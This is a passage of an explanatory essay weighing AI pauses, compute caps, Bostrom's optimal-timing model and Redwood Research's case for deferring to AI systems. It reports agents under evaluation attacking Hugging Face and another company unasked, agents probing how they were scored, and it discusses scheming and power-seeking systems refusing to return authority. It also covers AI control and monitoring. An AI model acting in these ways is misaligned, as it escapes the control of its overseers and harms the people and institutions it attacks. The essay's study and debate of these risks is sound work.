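- Cheap, copyable replacements for human workers might change society so much that a plan made beforehand no longer works.

Dickens's second reason is the most serious for people who want to wait, because it turns the main benefit of waiting into a danger. But he also says that the public already dislikes AI, and that if AI takes people's jobs, their anger may create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes this will happen but wouldn't rely on it.

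In *AI Pause: The Case for ASAP*, Katja Grace answers people who think the world can pause only once and want to save that pause for when it matters most. She thinks a first pause would make a second more likely, because governments would have built the machinery for pausing and the public would have seen that institutions can control a technology. She also points out that nobody can stop development the moment they decide to, because progress would continue while they negotiated.

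Commenters on her post gave reasons to doubt that practice helps. One argued that opponents of the COVID-19 lockdowns had since had years to organise, so a second round might be harder to impose. Another put the odds that an early pause would help a later one at about even, and feared that a badly designed pause, such as one that let China catch up, would discredit the idea. Others asked what she wanted to pause and what would have to happen before the pause ended.

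They also disagreed about speed. One thought the US government could get about 80% of the way just by ordering the big laboratories to stop, citing its recent restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model. But restricting public access to a model doesn't stop its developer from training the next one, and an agreement with China would take longer than a domestic order.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, wants a slowdown now so that developers can build the security and governance they will need to brake later (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In the podcast that Mowshowitz summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano explained that a laboratory might otherwise build a very powerful system and hold it back for safety, only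 for someone to steal it or the methods behind it. A last-minute pause is therefore worth little unless the laboratory can already protect what it has made.

### Where to put the limit

Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so it is hard to name a safe stopping point in advance. Christiano doubts that current risk assessment would detect in time that development was going wrong.

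Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert whom Shapira interviewed in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, is much less worried. He expects AI to cause security failures that fall well short of extinction and give people plenty of chances to stop. The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for his view, because it did little damage and alarmed a lot of people. Christiano thinks the same attack went almost the way an attempted AI takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Both men could be right about the July attack and still disagree about whether people will be able to respond to the next failure.

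If it might not, governments can't wait until a dangerous model exists to learn that the limit was too high. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that deleting the model wouldn't be enough, because a government could delete every copy it had and still be unable to prove this to its rivals. The trained weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett therefore wants the limit to apply before training, and to cover models that aren't dangerous themselves but could substantially help to build a dangerous one, or that somebody could modify into one. This would set the limit well before superintelligence, at AI that can do much of the work of AI research.

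Aguirre also wants to stop early, because companies that have spent heavily on a system will press to use it and others may steal it. Neither he nor Barnett can say exactly where the danger begins. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when the point of no return is coming, so he favors a conservative limit.

A law would ideally limit capability directly, but capability is hard to define. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AI can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and that people themselves become more capable as their tools improve. It suggests an alternative test: a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. This comes close to what matters for refusal, because it identifies the point at which people no longer contribute anything, but the test can't be run until the model exists.

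MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limits computation because it is easier to count in advance than capability, which its drafters would have preferred to limit. Its main threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap.

Any such number also goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a regulator had adopted Aguirre's cap in March 2025 and wanted to hold capability at the same level until December 2026, the low estimate would have required cutting the cap by a factor of about 7, to roughly seven times the computation used for GPT-4. The high estimate would have required cutting it by a factor of about 1,300, to around a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's figure. Carlsmith cites a halving time close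 to the low estimate, but even that rate requires frequent cuts.

Developers can also get more capability without a larger training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways: letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem, training a small model to imitate a large one, and adapting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation originally used to train it.

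Aguirre accepts that his caps will become harder to maintain and may eventually have to give way to rules based on risk or capability. He defends them as a way to gain time, but Barnett thinks governments would also need to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months. One option he discusses is tracking leading researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Supporters of a limit therefore have to defend some control over what scientists may investigate, which is far more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

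### Whether people could lift the limit later

Aguirre doesn't propose a permanent ban. People might later choose to build a controllable AGI, or even decide that machines would run the world better, but he wants them to make that choice with deep scientific understanding and after a worldwide discussion. The option-value argument applies here too, because governments can lift a ban but may be unable to undo superintelligence.

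However, a ban can be hard to lift. One of Grace's commenters brought up nuclear power, and Germany is an example. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, its government shut the country's oldest reactors for what it called a three-month moratorium. They never reopened, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. A ban on superintelligence could similarly last if officials and voters got used to it and nobody had set conditions for ending it.

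Under Aguirre's licensing scheme, a developer could get a licence for the most capable systems by giving quantitative guarantees of safety and control. It is unclear whether anyone could meet that standard, and if no one could, the requirement would amount to a permanent ban on those systems.

A long ban could also be more dangerous to lift. If research on efficient training continued during the ban, the first developers to resume could make a very large jump in capability, with no smaller steps to learn from. Restricting that research would reduce the jump, but might also slow the safety work that people need before they can lift the ban.

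### The cost of a limit that is too low

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping at Tool AI. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could drive 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody ever trained a bigger one. Still, Aguirre grants that cures for diseases would take longer, and he calls this "a real cost".

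Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think drastic restrictions could do much more harm. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, drastic measures based on fear of losing control will make things much worse. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

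If superintelligence cannot be built, a ban on it alone would do no harm. A limit on computation could still do harm by blocking ordinary systems, and how much would depend heavily on where the limit was set. Aguirre's cap was above the computation used for any model that existed when he proposed it. MIRI's threshold was below the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, a model already in use, so developers could not have trained another like it.

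Supporters of a low limit can reply that governments could raise it as they learned more, but might never recover from setting it too high. Aguirre adds that if people wait until they can build AGI safely, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". But raising the limit later would not help the people who died during the wait.

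## The case that delay costs more than it saves

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions more deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds the fullest case for speed on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped persuade many people that AI could destroy humanity, and he still thinks it might. He now calls himself a "worried optimist", according to Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026).

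### Risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas opponents often compare it to playing Russian roulette with everyone's life. A patient with advanced heart disease might die during surgery, but without it the disease will probably kill them within months. If the operation works, they gain many healthy years. It may be worth waiting for a better surgeon, though not for long. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, because nearly everyone now alive is on course to die within decades.

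His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He gives people alive today about 40 more years on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He then supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

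(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that Bostrom has no clinical evidence that people could live so long. But his argument also holds for much smaller gains. If success added only 20 years to the 40 people could otherwise expect, launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would be 67%.

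These thresholds apply only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, and few people in this debate want to rule it out forever. Aguirre would let people build it once they could control it, and Carlsmith wants a few more years for safety work. Someone could accept the 97% figure and still prefer to wait 20 years.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model therefore lets people choose when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Life expectancy is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

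P\* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below that level, they should launch immediately.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.051. P\* is then 32%, and the risk falls to that level after 8.8 years. Launching at once would give people 700 more years on average, while launching after 8.8 years would give them 774. At that point, another year of work would cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would lose a 68% chance of a very long life. The gain and the loss are about equal, so waiting longer would not help.

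The best wait is short when safety work is either very slow or very fast. With the same starting risk, launching immediately is best if researchers remove 1% of the risk each year, because waiting achieves little. If they remove 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If they halve the risk every year, it is 3.9 years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three ways. The table applies his formulas to the example with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

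| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.8 years | 32% |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Extra years are worth less to people who already have many | 9.1 years | 31% |

Discounting means caring less about something because it is further in the future. It makes people more careful because most of the 1,400 years are very distant, while the danger of dying at launch is close. A better life after launch makes them keener to reach it. The last change reflects a common kind of caution, since few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot.

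Discounting can also shorten the wait, because people who discount the future are less willing to put off a large improvement. If life after launch were ten times as good, people in this example would wait 8.3 years if they didn't discount the future, but less than six months if they discounted it at 3%.

Many researchers think the risk is much lower than 50%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a median forecast of around 5% for human extinction, with between 38% and 51% of researchers seeing at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, including a permanent loss of control. In Bostrom's basic model, if the initial risk is 5%, people should wait only if safety work removes more than about 37% of the risk each year. If the initial risk is 10%, the threshold is about 20%. Under this model, then, people with fairly ordinary views about AI risk have a strong reason to hurry.

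However, the basic model overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year from the start, which gives them 40 more years on average. Carlsmith puts the actual death rate at only 0.75% a year, because most people are young enough that their deaths are decades away. At that rate, when the risk is 32% and the model's best choice is to launch, deaths during another year of waiting would lower a person's chance of living to see a safe launch by about 0.5 percentage points instead of 1.7. The year would still cut the risk by 1.6 points, so it would be better to keep waiting. This doesn't justify waiting forever, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best waits are longer than the ones in the table.

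### A pause at the last moment

So far Bostrom has assumed that people can launch superintelligence whenever they like and that safety work proceeds at a steady pace. He next separates the time before AGI is available from any pause between building it and fully deploying it. In the first period, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can examine it directly, test it in confinement and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps a year, and much slower progress after that.

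An invented example shows why this favours a late pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI becomes available, and researchers halve it in the first year but can remove only 1% of it a year after that. In the basic model, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 3% if researchers halve it each year, but only while the risk is above 69% if they remove 1% of it a year. The best choice in this example is therefore to pause for a year and launch at 10% risk.

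Speeding up AGI can even make sense, because this burst of safety work then starts sooner. In one of Bostrom's cases, where AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For many settings, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. Amodei also thinks researchers learn more from stronger systems, but he wants companies to slow down before reaching the most dangerous levels of ability.

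Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. Researchers run a new test each time they have removed another 20% of the risk, and a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test. These tests can expose a terrible system, because it will fail repeatedly, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still help because people can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures. Bostrom says this benefit depends crucially on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to act on the results.

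The late pause therefore works only if people can still refuse. Someone has to hold back a finished system of enormous value while competitors try to match it, which Dickens expects to be much harder than stopping earlier. If the pause collapses, the launch in the invented example happens at 20% instead of 10%, and hurrying towards AGI has only brought the danger closer.

Paul Christiano warns that someone could steal a system held back for safety. He sees a 1 in 3 chance that, unless development slows, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If laboratories couldn't protect their models by then, developing them quickly ("swift to harbor") would leave no secure way to pause before full deployment ("slow to berth").

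The system could also do harm during the pause. Bostrom considers that the months around AGI might be more dangerous, for instance because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons, and he concludes that this favours a shorter pause. But he models the risk of losing control as arising at launch. In July, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating attacked Hugging Face, so a system can act on the outside world without a full release.

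### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. A pause that came too early could discredit later ones. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that didn't improve safety. An exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into military projects, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Ending the pause could also bring the same sudden jump in AI ability as lifting a long ban.

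A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge would probably be neither very old nor very sick, so they would always have personal reasons to wait a little longer. By the time the launch date arrived, a new group with the same reasons might have replaced them.

Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which a single leading company uses up its lead on safety. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he writes that any lead is now only a few months, while the best pause in his models can last years. A longer pause would need governments or an international agreement, which carry more of the dangers he lists. Bostrom told Joe Rogan that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could greatly improve safety, but he doubted that companies would manage one voluntarily,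 according to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of the interview.

### Whose interests count

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who are already alive. Leaving out everyone who might be born later greatly changes the results. Suppose someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and accepts Carlsmith's estimate of a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is about 64 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch is about 2%. This assumes that safety work can keep up the same pace for six decades.

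Even moderate concern for future generations changes the answer a lot. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their expected years of life to make humanity's survival more likely would wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would have fallen from 32% to 16%.

When readers objected online, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He considers it one of several views in a "moral parliament" and thinks it worth working out what it implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they were looking after living citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever exist, which is a fair description of most public spending. But one critic pointed out that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive does well, and few voters would accept that indifference.

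People also have wishes that a count of healthy years doesn't capture, such as wanting their children to outlive them or the world to carry on. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people might accept a faster pace for their parents' sake. He conceded in the online discussion that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

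Another reader tested the model by imagining that people could kill 97% of humanity for certain to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. In the first model this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people killed. Most people would find the trade monstrous, even though it would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that 97% is the point where life expectancy stops rising, and that he hadn't called such a risk acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. Both answers are reasonable, but they mean that a gain in life expectancy can't by itself justify a launch.

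The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes many of the same criticisms and adds one about consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. He is also alarmed that some settings favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk. In the basic model, this happens only if safety work removes less than about 0.06% of the risk each year, which makes waiting almost useless. Those settings are extreme, but Häggström's point about consent applies at any level of risk.

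The comparison with surgery fails because a heart patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Bostrom himself concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable, and that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members has more reason to hurry. A long delay would sacrifice a dying patient's legitimate interests. But an early launch would expose a healthy child, who cannot refuse, to a danger that might have been much smaller 20 years later.

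Safer ways to save lives might also exist. Bostrom calculates that if people expected the death rate from ageing to fall by 90% within five years without AGI, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. He thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if AGI is several decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. When readers raised this, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, and suggested that AI short of superintelligence might help achieve it. Aguirre wants to use AI this way. If limited systems can do more for medicine, delaying superintelligence would cause fewer deaths.

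### Whether the danger is overstated

Bostrom favours speed even though he takes the danger seriously, but others favour it because they think the danger is mostly imaginary. In July 2026 a veteran of the computer industry replied in the magazine Persuasion to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence. He accepts that AI needs regulation but calls the fear of extinction a trope of science fiction, and thinks AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. He argues that if someone used AI to design a deadly virus, others could use the same AI to design a vaccine, perhaps even one that works against all such viruses. He adds that slowing AI might deprive people of the tools they need against asteroids, runaway climate change or the collapse of electrical grids.

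The vaccine example leaves out how long defence takes. A vaccine needs trials, factories and distribution, while an attacker needs none of these. For similar reasons, Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would quickly lower death rates. Many of the listed tools also don't require superintelligence. The treaty Miotti wants could allow them, although a very low limit on computation might block some.

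The other threats are also too small to justify much haste. Carlsmith estimates that a ten-year delay would make humanity safer overall if it reduced the danger from AI by more than 1 percentage point.

The article in Persuasion then attacks three assumptions that its author finds behind the fear of superintelligence. One is that anyone can measure intelligence and compare machines with people. He considers intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty, and points out that passing the bar exam doesn't make a machine a competent lawyer. The political scientist James Fearon has similarly asked how anyone can define something that people cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk.

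People can also measure a dangerous ability without agreeing on what intelligence is. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test still measured performance on a practical task, although the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

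The second assumption is that AI can improve itself without limit. The author argues that AI that writes programs is only the latest step in a long history of easier programming languages, and that almost every process eventually levels off. He is probably right that progress will level off somewhere, but it could do so far above human ability. The evidence on how quickly AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Amodei considers this speedup the main cause of the faster progress since the summer. But Epoch AI found in October that GPT-5.6 Sol, given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, achieved only 15% of the gain from a recent human-made training method it hadn't seen, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. AI systems are not yet interchangeable with human researchers, which is a reason to doubt the shortest forecasts but not to consider the process harmless.

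The third is that AI systems will develop goals of their own and decide to exterminate people. The July attack complicates both sides' arguments. The evaluation group METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring them, which is very different from wanting to kill people. But about 700 agents joined in attacking another company, which nobody had asked them to do. The author is also reassured that users can read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. The agents' reasoning helped METR explain the attack afterwards, but OpenAI hadn't used it to stop them in time.

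*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments that AI threatens human existence, and suggests that such doubts may strengthen the case for working on poverty, global health and climate change instead. This is a reason to spend less effort on AI risk, but not to build superintelligence sooner.

The two cases for speed also weaken each other. Bostrom's patient gains 1,400 years only if AI becomes far more capable than all of today's medical researchers. If the article in Persuasion is right that AI will level off as another useful technology, there is less to fear, but also no enormous benefit to justify the risk.

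## The case for handing decisions over on conditions

If AI becomes better than people at research and strategy, organisations that insist on human decisions will be slower and often worse at what they do. Some safety researchers conclude that people will hand a lot of authority to AI systems whether or not anyone recommends it, so they concentrate on the conditions for doing so. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes in detail what those conditions might be. Redwood Research is a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, which means safeguards that would prevent a catastrophe even if an AI system tried to cause one. It expects these safeguards to stop working once systems are capable enough, after which anyone who uses the systems has to trust them.

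### What people would hand over

Redwood Research calls this trust "deference". Under full deference, AI systems would do almost all the work of building their successors. They would also deal with outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned AI or a terrorist's bioweapon, and decide when to make AI more capable. People would keep the long-run decisions that depend on values, including how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The systems would have to stay corrigible, meaning they would accept correction from some group of people or an institution that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government.

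The aim is to preserve option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. Dangers from AI may need a response within weeks, but a decision about how to govern the planet can wait for decades. In the OECD's forest example, handing over only the urgent decisions would be like hiring someone to fight fires without letting them decide whether to clear the land for farming.

AI systems that are handed decisions may have to close off some of the options they were meant to preserve. Redwood Research suggests that these systems could gain time for safety work by making agreements with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them. Sabotaging another country's laboratory could start a war, which would leave fewer choices for the people who were supposed to settle the long-run questions. Redwood Research also thinks the systems might sometimes have to build AI too capable for them to align confidently, because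 a rival would otherwise become even more dangerous.

People can also defer to AI on only some tasks. They might trust it with alignment research, for instance, but keep making strategic choices themselves until later systems have earned trust there too. Redwood Research expects partial deference to matter well before full deference does, but doesn't expect it to last, because human thinking could quickly become too slow to compete.

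Redwood Research would much rather have more time and considers a rushed handover hugely risky. But it claims that if developers can't get more time, full deference is probably their best remaining strategy.

### Starting with weaker systems

Redwood Research wants people to defer to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, roughly at the level of top human experts. Weaker systems are less likely to be scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims while appearing to cooperate), and people can check their work more easily. They would still be fast, perhaps more than 30 times as fast as a person. An even faster system wouldn't shorten the several months that people may need to prepare a safe handover.

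Redwood Research worries that companies will put off a handover because it sounds frightening, while they keep building more powerful AI. They would then have to trust a system that was harder to check.

The first systems wouldn't need to be perfect if they made their successors more trustworthy. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". As an invented example, suppose the first system has a 2% chance of building a successor that people can't trust, and the process repeats 30 times. If the chance stays at 2%, there is about a 45% chance that at least one successor is untrustworthy. If each trustworthy system halves the chance for the next one, the total is about 4%.

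Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but admits that nobody knows how hard it is to reach. Staying in it also takes work that a careless rival can skip. If the rival needs three months to reach some level of ability, an equally well-equipped developer that puts as much effort into trustworthiness as into capability needs six, so it must start with a three-month lead to keep up. If trustworthiness takes ten times as much effort as capability, the developer needs a 30-month lead. Redwood Research thinks the extra effort could be anywhere from negligible to more than ten times the effort spent on capability. It tentatively guesses that, after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead.

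That figure leaves out much of the danger, because a good start means that the first systems aren't scheming. The article mostly assumes that developers have solved scheming separately, and that the systems behave the same whether or not they recognise a test. Even then, developers would have to use tests to judge how a system will handle work that nobody can check.

The standard for going ahead can also change. Redwood Research would have people defer to AI once they judge that deferring is better than the alternatives. Those alternatives get worse as time runs out, so the conditions would weaken as the pressure grew, and people could reasonably accept a handover that they would have rejected a year earlier.

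### Whether people could take authority back

AI systems that behave well while people are in charge may behave differently once the systems are in charge, and nobody can fully test this beforehand. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* names this problem after Shakespeare's King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him and learns only afterwards how they treat him once he has no power.

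Whether people can get their authority back depends heavily on why they want it back. A corrigible system would return it if people changed their minds, or if the system was loyal but had poor judgement. A system that wanted power for itself would refuse. If the danger is that the system seeks power, the chance that withdrawal works (r) is close to zero under full deference, because people have already given up the safeguards that would restrain it. Redwood Research thinks recovery would be somewhat likelier with a weaker system but doesn't consider this a promising hope. Corrigibility therefore keeps people's options open mainly when the system is already loyal to them.

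Even with a loyal system, people would need their own information about what it was doing. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, has warned about the risks of a handover and, according to thezvi, wants companies to report to the US government how much of their AI development they have automated. People would also need to keep the skills to take the work back, and the Polish endoscopists may have lost some of theirs within three months. A law could make an AI system's authority lapse on a fixed date unless people renewed it, but this would help only if they could manage without the system. Otherwise, they would renew its authority every time.

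The main objection to a temporary handover is that competition would stop people from ending it, even if the AI would return authority as soon as they asked. Suppose AI makes decisions 20 times as fast as people, and a company takes its decisions back for a month to check them. In that month, it gets through a twentieth of the work its rivals do. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon already sees this pattern, observing in a comment quoted by thezvi that organisations end up hastening powerful AI and giving more of themselves to it, whatever they set out to do.

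Authority is sometimes returned after a handover. The US government took over the country's railways in December 1917 and returned them in March 1920. By then the war that had justified the takeover was over, and the railway companies still existed and knew how to run trains. A handover to AI might satisfy neither condition. Competition between companies and states, unlike a war, has no formal end, and the human organisations that used to do the work may have disappeared.

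People could also get authority back from AI without the public getting any of it. Redwood Research's corrigible systems would answer to "some group of humans", which could be a government or a company's board. Boaz Barak, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, is particularly worried about this. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory, he wrote that a future controlled by either AI or a few unelected people would be bad, even if everybody was well off.

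### The silent consensus

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry already expect a permanent handover. He called this expectation the "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture, which he gave in his own name and adapted for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Some of these people think the result would be good, while others are resigned to it because they can't picture people staying in charge of machines far more intelligent than they are. Ball argues that this could happen without AI rebelling. People could make one sensible decision to delegate after another and end up as passengers in a very nice car, with no say in where it goes.

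Ball rejects this future, but he also rejects the easiest argument against it, that AI is a mere tool with no real understanding. He considers that a form of denial, now that AI is solving problems people had failed to solve for decades. If human authority depended on being the most intelligent, it would end when AI became more intelligent. Ball instead bases it on the fact that people built the civilisation AI would be running and have to live with what happens to it. A citizen doesn't lose the right to vote because a neighbour has better judgement, and Ball sees no reason why a clever machine should change that.

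This argument is about who is entitled to decide, so better AI judgement could not refute it. But a right that people can't use in practice gives them only a legal power to refuse, and Ball grants that it is hard to describe how people would stay in control. Mowshowitz states the same worry more bluntly, claiming that no stable alternative exists.

### The dispute over Anthropic

The argument became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters usually give the example of self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less once there is statistical evidence that the software is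 safer than human drivers, and that by the same logic it would be irrational, or even unethical, to keep AI from preventing disasters that people can't.

Mills connected this view with earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. He also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The article also cited an old Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". thezvi traced the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubted that the company had fully approved it.

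Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that for thousands of years advocates of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions than democracy can make. He thinks people should refuse autocracy even if the promise is true, and that the case against it applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished governing from completing tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a piece of software from start to finish. He thinks automating such tasks will often save lives, but he might slow or stop it where it would eliminate too many jobs or let AI improve itself too quickly. He added that people may simply want to keep doing some things themselves.

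So Amodei and Ball agree on the principle, and for nearly the same reason. Most of the remarks Mills collected also fit Amodei's distinction, because they concern tasks or are predictions. Amodei's idea of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources fits it badly, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered the idea as one uncertain possibility and said the distribution could reflect human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that his reply did not address the earlier remarks.

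The main defence of conditional handover also comes from his distinction. Nobody can refuse all delegation, and hardly anybody wants to. thezvi called the Axios framing uncharitable and pointed out that his own coding assistant was making decisions as he wrote. A hospital that banned every automated decision would have to switch off equipment that keeps patients alive.

The evidence for delegating decisions to AI is best where the authority involved is narrow, as with self-driving cars. People can count crashes, compare the software with human drivers, and take it off the road if it does worse. But nobody can run a country's foreign policy thousands of times to see whether AI does it better, and people don't agree on what would count as better. Redwood Research is concerned with work that is hard to test like this, where mistakes may show up late or never.

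Amodei's distinction is hardest to maintain in AI research. Building the next model is a task, but whoever does it helps shape every later system. Castro (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate machines governing people from machines doing more of people's work. Anthropic said in early November that it didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models on its own, without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Full deference would give AI that job. Yet according to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that each new Claude directly speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Amodei accepts that this process may need limits but hasn't said exactly where human supervision would stop being meaningful.

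His critics' statements are also weak evidence of what their companies will do, because the executives all sell competing products to a public that is increasingly hostile to AI. Altman said that curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control over the future in return. Wang wanted the industry to leave its default path. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported Amodei's complaint that some rival executives repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The statistician Will Fithian made a similar complaint about Wang, who hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so (Common Dreams). Jan Leike also disavowed the silent consensus. His statement is a little more informative because he joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment, and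 it counts against reading the Axios report as a description of everyone at the company.

### Barak's proposal and the cap it needs

Barak has gone further than most opponents of a handover in describing alternatives. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he criticised the idea of AI as a benevolent dictator. He thinks Amodei's imagined economy would make AI systems like parents to humans, looking after them and deciding how to reward or punish them.

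Barak also doubts that developers can leave safety to an AI scientist. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), he argues that safety needs many layers of defence, which no single brilliant idea will provide. He also expects no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research by itself and the large-scale use of powerful agents. This second point is a serious difficulty for Redwood Research, whose plan needs the trusted systems to have some time before the worst dangers arrive. Redwood Research hopes to create that gap by deferring early and keeping a lead, which only a developer that is already ahead can do.

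In an online discussion of *six thoughts on ai safety*, Barak argued that people will always need a way to detect bad behaviour, because some AI systems may be misaligned even if most are not. He proposed that aligned systems monitor the others and stay ahead of them. People would delegate much of the monitoring to AI but keep the authority to decide how to respond to what it found.

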